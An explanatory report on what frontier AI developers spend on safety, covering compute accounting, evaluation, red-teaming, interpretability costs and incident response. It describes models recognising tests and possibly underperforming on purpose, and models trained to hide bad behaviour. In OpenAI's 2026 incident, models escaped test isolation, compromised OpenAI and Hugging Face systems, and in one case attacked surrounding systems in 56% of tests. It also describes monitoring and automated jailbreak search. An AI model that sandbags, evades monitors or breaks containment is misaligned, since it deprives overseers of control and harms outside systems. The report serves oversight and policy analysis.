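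If the developer had promised a set number of chip-hours each quarter, on a stated type of chip and for a stated list of projects, an auditor could have checked the promise and the team could have planned around it.

### How many people work on safety?

There seems to be no current, well-sourced count of safety staff at any leading developer. Estimates circulate, but they are not much use without a source or a definition of "safety staff".

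The best company-wide figure is for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The figure comes from the company's registration filing and covers all staff, including salespeople and accountants, so it doesn't show how many people work on safety. The 40 specialists in the earlier example would be less than 1% of that workforce.

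Kahn reports that about 25 people remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company disbanded it in May 2024, after the team's leaders had left. This figure excludes people elsewhere at OpenAI who tested models before release or handled misuse, so it isn't a count of the company's whole safety staff, even for that month.

A useful count of safety staff would first have to define who qualifies. Alignment and interpretability researchers clearly do. Security engineers protect model weights, which the frameworks treat as a safety measure, but they also protect customer data and trade secrets. Moderators who ban abusive users do a kind of safety work, though few of them could evaluate a model for biological risks. Many engineers work on safety for only part of the week. A company could therefore truthfully publish a large or a small number, and readers couldn't tell from either how many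 people could work on an evaluation during the release window.

Person-weeks by type of work would be more informative than a headcount, and Anthropic may already have much of the data needed to estimate them. IT之家 reports that the company compiled a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents to measure how far AI has taken over its research. Anthropic could sort the same tasks by purpose to estimate what share concern safety, but it would also need to know how long each task took to estimate person-weeks.

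Figures for human workload are rare, but IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's systems for reviewing its AI agents' actions flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. If each review took two hours (an invented figure), the work would occupy two or three people full time. Automated checks do nearly all of the sorting, so the number of transcripts a company monitors is a poor guide to how many people it needs.

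### How could a developer count its safety compute?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to account for all of a developer's compute. They want to make it possible to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips away from capabilities research (work to make models more capable). The same accounts would give outsiders a better idea of how much compute goes to safety.

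A company would first log everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, what chips it uses and when, its code and data, and which other jobs it starts. The company would then convert time on different chips into a common unit, such as one hour on an Nvidia H100, and estimate how much capacity sat idle. AI models and people would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them.

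Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a made-up company. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, and the remaining 7% is idle. If we generously assume that all the "other research" is safety work, there are several ways to state the company's safety share.

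| What counts as safety | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All research compute | 6% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All research compute plus the classifiers | 11% |

Two developers that reported giving 4% and 11% of their resources to safety work might allocate them in the same way, and both figures could be correct if the developers define safety work differently. Comparisons between companies therefore mean little until they agree on what to count.

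Work with more than one purpose is harder to classify. Suppose engineers build a test of whether a model cheats on programming tasks. The safety team uses it to decide whether the model is fit for release, and the training team then uses it to make the next model more reliable, a quality customers will pay for. Dean and Larsen would call this capabilities work, because their category includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects". They admit they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

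Their rule makes sense for verifying a slowdown, where the main danger is that a company will relabel capabilities research as safety. But it undercounts safety work because it leaves out research that serves both purposes. If 6% of research compute goes purely to safety, 14% to mixed work and 80% purely to capabilities, the rule gives a safety share of 6%, while a company that wants to look responsible could include the mixed work and claim 20%. Anthropic calls its own 6% figure conservative, which suggests that it is nearer the bottom of such a range than the top. A developer could avoid the problem by reporting mixed work as a separate category.

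To make relabelling harder, Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute reported outside capabilities were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to spot the mislabelling from the company's own description.

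Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company. That may be accurate enough to check whether capabilities research has fallen from 64% of compute to 20%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that their example company uses for other research.

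They suggest that companies first put these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to documents that carry heavier liability, such as financial disclosures. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion.

Auditors may also be unable to publish everything they find. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Compute logs that contain code and data would be at least as sensitive,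 so the public would probably see only a total and an auditor's opinion of it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to what its internal risk teams have, and to have them monitor measures like the compute share.

### Is 6% a lot or a little?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That share is much higher than Anthropic's 6%, but the difference doesn't by itself show that Anthropic falls short. The proposal concerns money, which also pays for people, and it includes ethical use as well as safety.

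The two figures can still be compared roughly. Suppose compute makes up 60% of a developer's research budget (also an invented number) and 6% of that compute goes to safety. Safety compute is then 3.6% of the budget. To reach a third, the developer would have to spend about 74% of the rest of its research budget, which is mostly salaries, on safety. If compute were more than about 71% of the budget, the developer could not reach a third even by assigning every researcher to safety. A developer that gives 6% of its compute to safety is therefore very unlikely to meet the proposal unless compute is a small part of its research budget.

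None of this shows whether 6% is enough for the work a developer has promised. Outsiders don't know how many chip-hours that is, how the company divides them between evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability, or whether people are scarcer than chips. Teams also differ in how much compute they can use, so one with a 20% share may have to turn down experiments when one with 1% does not.

Refused requests are better evidence of a shortage. According to Kahn's sources, a lack of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, so the shadow price of compute was above zero: more chips would have let the team do more. As of July 2026, nothing comparable is public about Anthropic's safety teams. If developers published how much compute and staff time their safety teams requested and received each quarter, outsiders could see where the budget fell short of the teams' plans, even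 without knowing its total size.

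## What do evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability cost?

Some of the promised work has a published price, though the budgets behind it are mostly secret. Most of these prices come from nonprofits, academics and government institutes, which often pay for access to models that developers run on their own chips. The prices suggest that compute costs rarely stop developers from finishing their tests. Developers more often run short of calendar time for evaluations, skilled attackers for red-teaming, and experienced researchers for interpretability. Outside testers also run short of compute and model access.

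### What an evaluation takes

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes nearly every step of one kind of evaluation. The evaluation estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. The evaluators build tasks, draw out the model's full ability, run the tests, grade the results and check transcripts of what the model did. A developer would also have to decide what the results mean for the release.

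Building a task takes expert time to write the instructions, prepare the software in which the model will work, and devise a scoring method that is hard to cheat. METR also pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks so that it knows how long each takes a person. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR bases its estimates only on successful attempts. If half of all attempts failed (an invented rate) and METR wanted three successes, it would pay for about six attempts, or $48,000 for one task. Lee also doubts that METR could recruit enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to make time.

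AI models are not yet much help in designing evaluations. METR asked models to design new ones, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Next, evaluators try to get the model's best performance. They connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps, and try it on a small practice set of tasks. They then adjust the scaffold until any failures reflect the model's limits rather than a broken tool. For an unreleased model, they must also set up access controls and debug unfamiliar interfaces. Doing this work badly makes the model look weaker than it is, and so does a small compute budget. *Optimal stopping* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that tests with fixed budgets can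 systematically underestimate what models can do as agents, especially newer models.

Test runs are fairly quick. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which should in theory take about a day. The runs also cost little by a leading AI developer's standards. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through a related test that includes images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks, and about $46,000 for 242 agent runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because of the expected cost of about $20,000, which is a lot for a university group.

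Tests for dangerous capabilities can be much larger. AISI reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a test that used 300 million would cost $3,000, and a hundred such tests would cost $300,000. A developer could afford that but might not have enough chips free when it needs them.

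People then have to check the results. METR looks for reward hacks, which are runs that the model passed by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers check the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR doesn't say how many hours this takes. If it flagged a tenth of 1,000 runs and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every flagged run, checking would take 100 hours, or two and a half person-weeks.

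METR's process typically takes at least one to two weeks, not counting the time to build the tasks. In practice, the runs take more than a day because the software breaks or a task needs fixing and METR has to start again. If everything went smoothly, the evaluation would take five days, and chips that finished the runs instantly would save only one of them. More compute therefore does little to shorten the process unless the developer also has more people to set up the tests and read the transcripts.

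METR can't test every important model. Its May 2026 update had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR cites limited capacity as one reason for such gaps. A developer with legal duties can't skip a model in this way. It also has to decide whether to release the model, and no developer seems to have published how much senior staff time that decision takes.

### What does an uplift trial cost?

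An uplift trial, like the one Anthropic ran with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measures how much better people do a task with an AI model's help. Developers could also run these trials with experts. No developer or tester appears to have published the price of an expert trial, but METR has published the hours for an expert trial on AI research.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. At METR's minimum rate for human baselines, eight hours would cost $400 per participant, or $20,000 for 50 participants. A biology trial would probably cost much more, since it might need a laboratory, safety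 supervision and several weeks of each participant's time.

Recruiting participants is also getting harder. METR's earlier trials compared software developers working with and without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed it up. The study therefore probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Comparing two models, as METR did in the newer pilot, avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but it shows only how much better one model is than the other.

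### Why evaluations are getting more expensive

Evaluators need tasks that the best models can't yet do, or they can't tell where those models' abilities end. METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and the best models had nearly outgrown it by the time of METR's progress report for that winter. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that adding or removing a single task could have moved METR's estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks.

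These longer tasks quickly become expensive. METR (2026) calculated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Even at this slower pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The hardest tasks in METR's earlier set took people about 30 hours, which costs $1,500 at the minimum rate. To keep up with a year of growth, METR would need 300-hour tasks, at $15,000 per attempt.

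Calendar time is a bigger obstacle than the $15,000. A person working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks for a 300-hour task. At the faster pace, the task would have to be about 515 hours long and would take 13 weeks, by which time the models' horizon would have doubled again. Evaluators can avoid some of this delay by asking experts to estimate task lengths, as METR already does for some tasks, but such estimates are less reliable than timing people.

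Dangerous tasks also need many repetitions. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, it will fail all six of METR's usual runs 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An evaluator would need 29 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. For a two-hour task, 29 runs take little compute, but for a task that takes a model days, they could use a large part of the compute available before release. AISI has built a tool, optstop, that saves compute by stopping tests once results are precise or stable enough, but it doesn't make tasks faster to build.

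Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR's progress report describes them as typically aware of being tested and able to behave better as a result. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A good result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it noticed the test, so evaluators have to do extra work to tell which.

One remedy is a more realistic test. To simulate work inside a company, for example, evaluators may have to invent years of plausible emails, code and documents that fit together. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but is unsure whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is treating a task as a possible test, by monitoring its written reasoning or using probes, simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity.

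If a model recognises a share p of its tests and evaluators discard those runs, they need 1/(1 − p) times as many runs to end up with the same number, which is twice as many at 50% and ten times as many at 90%. The remaining runs may still be misleading, however many there are, because the model might fail to notice only the least suspicious tests, which may tempt it least to misbehave, or it might recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

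No evaluator seems to have published how much more staff time and compute an evaluation needs because models can recognize when they are being tested. It probably adds more staff time than compute, because experts have to make the tests realistic and people have to judge ambiguous transcripts.

### Red-teaming by experts, outsiders and machines

Few people have the combination of skills that a human red team needs. To test safeguards against biological weapons, for instance, a team has to get past the safeguards and then judge whether the model's answer would help an attacker. A developer can search more widely for attacks with a bug bounty, which pays members of the public for successful ones, but the results may take months.

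In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The program had hundreds of participants, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). The company tested its automated system on eight questions from the bounties with each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

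A two-day attack fits into a three-week release window, unlike a bounty that takes months. But the comparison covers only one kind of safeguard and eight questions people had already chosen. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute the system used or how long it took to build. Human experts still have to choose what to attack and then fix the weaknesses, so automation may mostly move the shortage of experts from finding flaws to fixing them.

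In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* doesn't name the testers or the companies, so it is hard to tell how common such short periods are. Outside testers also often share one rate-limited connection to the model and quickly reach its usage caps.

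A short test period limits testers even more when they share a connection. If five testers equally share a connection that handles 5 million tokens an hour, each gets 1 million an hour, so a test that needs 300 million tokens would take twelve and a half days. A tester with only five days could finish 40% of it, however much money or staff they had. The developer could remove this limit by giving testers more capacity.

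Testers are in a weak position to ask companies for better terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to keep good relations with them. He thinks short test periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result partly from this dependence.

Test material can also be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit zero-days, which are serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. It would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 zero-days (an invented number) would cost $2 million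 to $4 million. The benchmark would also lose value over time as people published or patched the flaws.

One frontier AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. This would save money, but the test would become an attempt to find weaknesses in real systems. Models would also be harder to compare, since each might find different flaws.

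Complaints about short test periods predate the Axios article. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

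The efficiency argument is partly right. With Anthropic's system, some attacks now take days instead of months, so a shorter test period does not necessarily mean a worse test. But METR needs at least one to two weeks for one evaluation with tasks it has already built, and the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. An outside team that gets a new model for a few days can repeat tests it has already prepared, but it has little time to investigate anything unexpected, and that investigation is much of the reason for having a red team.

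### What interpretability requires

Much interpretability research begins with a dictionary of features, the patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often build one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activity of the model they want to understand. If x is the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes

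f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where f is a much longer list, with one entry for each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from it. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of f end up as zero and researchers can study the few nonzero ones. To train the autoencoder, they first have to run the original model to collect a vast number of examples of x.

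A dictionary shows which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. Researchers can trace these steps, called a circuit, with cross-layer transcoders. Models process text in a series of layers, and each transcoder feature reads from one layer and helps reproduce the output of that layer and every later one. Transcoders for a model with L layers therefore need L(L + 1)/2 sets of output weights, rather than L if each feature served only its own layer. For a model with 40 layers, that is 820 sets instead of 40.

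*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that training these transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. It describes scaling the method to frontier models, which have far more parameters, as intractable. That may be too pessimistic for a rich developer. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 5,000 GPU-hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 100 times as long for a model 100 times larger. The larger model would then need 500,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 10,000 chips. The compute needed could grow faster than this, but simpler methods already work on large models. In 2024, for example, Anthropic built a dictionary with tens of millions of features for Claude 3 Sonnet.

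Researchers' time is probably scarcer. After training the transcoders, they run a prompt, calculate which features influenced which others, discard the weak connections and work out what the remaining features mean. They then change some of those features in the original model to check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that understanding one circuit took a person a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take 75 person-weeks, and a thousand prompts is a tiny sample of what a model does. AI models can now do some of the labelling and analysis, but people still have to check the explanations.

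Much of this work also has to start again with each new model. Anthropic warned in its *Previous goals* that applying interpretability techniques to new frontier models risked "taking longer than initial release dates". A developer that wants interpretability evidence before a release therefore has to choose methods it can apply quickly or start on earlier versions of the model.

### Is interpretability worth what it displaces?

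Barez and colleagues warn that heavy investment in interpretability could make AI systems less safe overall. The research takes a lot of compute and human effort, and current methods scale poorly to larger models. Other measures, such as safety training and filters on what a model does, can often reduce risk sooner. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also raises the possibility that the resources needed for interpretability will grow faster than models' capabilities.

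The survey also describes a "complete understanding" trap. A developer that refused to release a model until it fully understood how the model works might wait indefinitely, and in the meantime the public would miss the model's benefits and researchers couldn't learn from its real use. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical standards, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. They advise anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

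This is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't show that any developer now puts too much into interpretability. It lists the diversion of resources as a long-term risk and false confidence in incomplete explanations as a current one. The argument also assumes that a developer can move the resources to other safety work. An expert on circuits may not be much use to a team that tests models for biological risks. If such experts would otherwise do capabilities research, or leave, cutting interpretability would add little to other safety work.

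Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave work on them a lower priority. In December 2025 the team argued for "pragmatic interpretability", which means starting from a specific safety problem, measuring progress on a test task and using the simplest method that works. This approach needs fewer resources and gives results sooner than other researchers' more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer as much of a model as they can, but it may miss dangers that nobody has thought of turning into a test task.

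Anthropic has a more ambitious target, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. It has not announced reaching this target, and its more detailed public goal has lapsed. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to include interpretability in its checks of how models behave, and to aim for useful evidence that behavioural tests alone could not provide. The target date was 1 October. Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of that plan but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part.

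Anthropic retired its interpretability goal on 19 October. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explains that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. It is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and none of its current goals mentions interpretability. Anthropic is still doing the work, but outsiders no longer have a dated promise to judge it by.

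The best argument for protecting interpretability is that a developer may need it most when its other tests stop working. A model that recognises evaluations can change its behaviour, but the internal activity behind that behaviour may be harder to hide. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour. Standard tests missed it, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because deception that arises by itself may look different from deception that researchers trained into a model. A capable model might also learn to disguise its internal activity.

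Interpretability also takes years to develop, so a developer has to start the research well before it needs the results. Suppose a team could spend 100 person-weeks either on improving the tests for one release or on a research project with a 20% chance of producing a tool that helps as much with each of the next eight releases. The research is worth 1.6 times as much on average (0.2 × 8), even though it will probably fail. With a 10% chance of success, it would be worth only 0.8 times as much. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, and a manager who has to meet a release date has good reason to favour the tests.

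Interpretability research can also reduce the staff time and compute that other safety work needs. Evaluators could use probes to identify test results they should distrust, and red teams could use knowledge of a model's circuits to choose their attacks. These benefits are a reason to protect a budget for interpretability, especially for methods that other teams can use soon, but they don't justify delaying every release until researchers fully understand the model.

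### Which costs are known?

In the table, "measured" means the people who did the work recorded and published the figure. "Reported" covers estimates, typical figures and statements to journalists. "Unknown" means no figure appears to be public.

| Item | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | | |
| One pass through a programming benchmark | Several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 (*EarlyEval*) | Measured |
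| One agent on eight benchmarks | Median of roughly $800 (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*) | Measured |
| One expensive model on a web-browsing benchmark | About $20,000 (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) | Reported |
| One human attempt at a 160-hour task | At least $8,000 (Lee) | Reported |
| One time-horizon evaluation with existing tasks | At least one to two weeks (METR) | Reported |
| Price of an expert uplift trial | No figure | Unknown |
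| Extra work because models recognise tests | No figure | Unknown |
| **Red-teaming** | | |
| Automated attack on biological weapons classifiers | 24 to 48 hours (Anthropic) | Measured |
| Compute for that attack | No figure | Unknown |
| Bug bounty on the same classifiers | Weeks to months (Anthropic) | Reported |
| Information about one zero-day | $50,000 to $100,000 (Axios) | Reported |
| Expert hours a developer spends on each model | No figure | Unknown |
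| **Interpretability** | | |
| Cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model | Thousands of GPU-hours (Barez and colleagues) | Reported |
| The same for a frontier model | No figure | Unknown |
| Understanding one circuit by hand | A few hours in 2025 (Anthropic) | Reported |
| Researcher time for each release | No figure | Unknown |

Developers could supply several of the missing details without revealing how their models work. Belfield (2025) proposes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that developers disclose, before training a frontier model, which teams will evaluate and red-team it, what resources those teams will have and how many weeks they will get. After release, outsiders could check whether the teams had received what the developer promised.

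## What does incident response take from other safety work?

Unlike evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability research, incident response can't be scheduled in advance. Legal deadlines may start running within hours of an incident's discovery, and the people who best understand what the model did are often evaluators and researchers with other work due that week. A serious incident can also force a developer to switch off the systems its safety teams use, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

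*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes an incident response framework for frontier models that starts with preparation. It focuses mainly on dangers that emerge after release. OpenAI's incident began before release, during an internal test.

### How soon must a developer report?

Legal deadlines for a first report range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
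|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
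| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines in days. These deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

Someone first has to decide which definitions an event meets, often before anyone knows exactly what happened. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the event would usually count only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the Code, a serious cyberattack is enough. Companies also have their own definitions. According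 to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

After the first report, the Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports have to cover the chain of events and its root cause, so lawyers can't write them without the engineers. An incident that took ten weeks to resolve would probably need four reports to the AI Office alone. The Code also requires signatories to give this work resources appropriate to the severity of the incident, but again doesn't specify an amount.

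### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

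The incident therefore arose from safety work. Evaluators need versions with few safeguards, which are also the most dangerous to run, so more thorough testing can cause incidents as well as take staff away from responding to them.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its largest training runs and internal use of its most capable models. That is a reasonable way to ration monitoring, but it depends on knowing in advance which work is dangerous.

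OpenAI first paused much of its inference (running trained models to produce output). According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered frontier models on its research computers wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

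OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.) During the halt, staff hardened the research environments, red-teamed them and extended monitoring to more of the company's work.

A separate problem soon added to OpenAI's safety work. On 7 August the company announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security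 requirements and expanded its tests of the model's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs. Many other workloads were also waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first.

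According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and was preparing to release the model with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

The training halt lasted two weeks, but the changes that followed took about three months. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October the company published accounts of its stronger containment and its new monitoring system, which by then also covered outside use of Astra. OpenAI's 18 November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents isolated environments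 and monitoring as standard parts of how the company develops models.

### What did the response delay, and what did it advance?

OpenAI hasn't published a list of the safety projects it delayed. But the first pause covered any frontier-model run that could execute code, and a lot of safety research depends on such runs, including evaluations of models as agents. OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment workloads first also implies that some of them were waiting.

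These workloads moved first, so they didn't have to compete with capabilities research, but safety and security staff still lost the time they spent on the response. OpenAI refers to "substantial engineering work" and to "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no staff hours, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work was done by people who would otherwise have been doing planned safety work.

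The response clearly advanced some other safety work, such as red-teaming of containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its research systems. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which gave engineers more to fix.

OpenAI also gained a new evaluation. It uses the hardest tasks from the test that led to the incident to check whether a model tries to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of the simulated tests, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The result is encouraging, but Astra could also have held back because it recognised the test.

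Interpretability benefited more narrowly. The first stage of the new monitoring reads models' internal activity, as probes do, so a method from interpretability research is now a permanent part of incident detection. This is a real case of the sharing described in the earlier hypothetical example, where one detector served both teams. The new monitoring doesn't show that OpenAI protected slower research, such as tracing circuits, which would have done little to secure its systems that August.

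The response favoured work that could prevent another incident of the same kind, such as a better sandbox, which does little for an evaluation of biological risks. It is hard to say how much of the change the break-in caused, because Astra's test results would have required tighter security anyway.

### What monitoring costs after the incident

Part of the response was monitoring that will permanently use compute. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

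Constantin calls the overhead "a fifth of the machine", which is too high. Monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 used by the monitored inference, so it takes a sixth of the combined total. OpenAI also has chips doing work that this system doesn't monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. The company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

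That share determines how much compute monitoring takes from everything else. If 40 of every 100 units of research compute went to monitored inference (an invented share), monitoring would add 8 units, or about 7% of the new total. That is more than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic estimated for all its safety work during one week in July, although the two companies may count monitoring differently. If a developer could not add chips, a monitored job that used to take 30 days would take 36.

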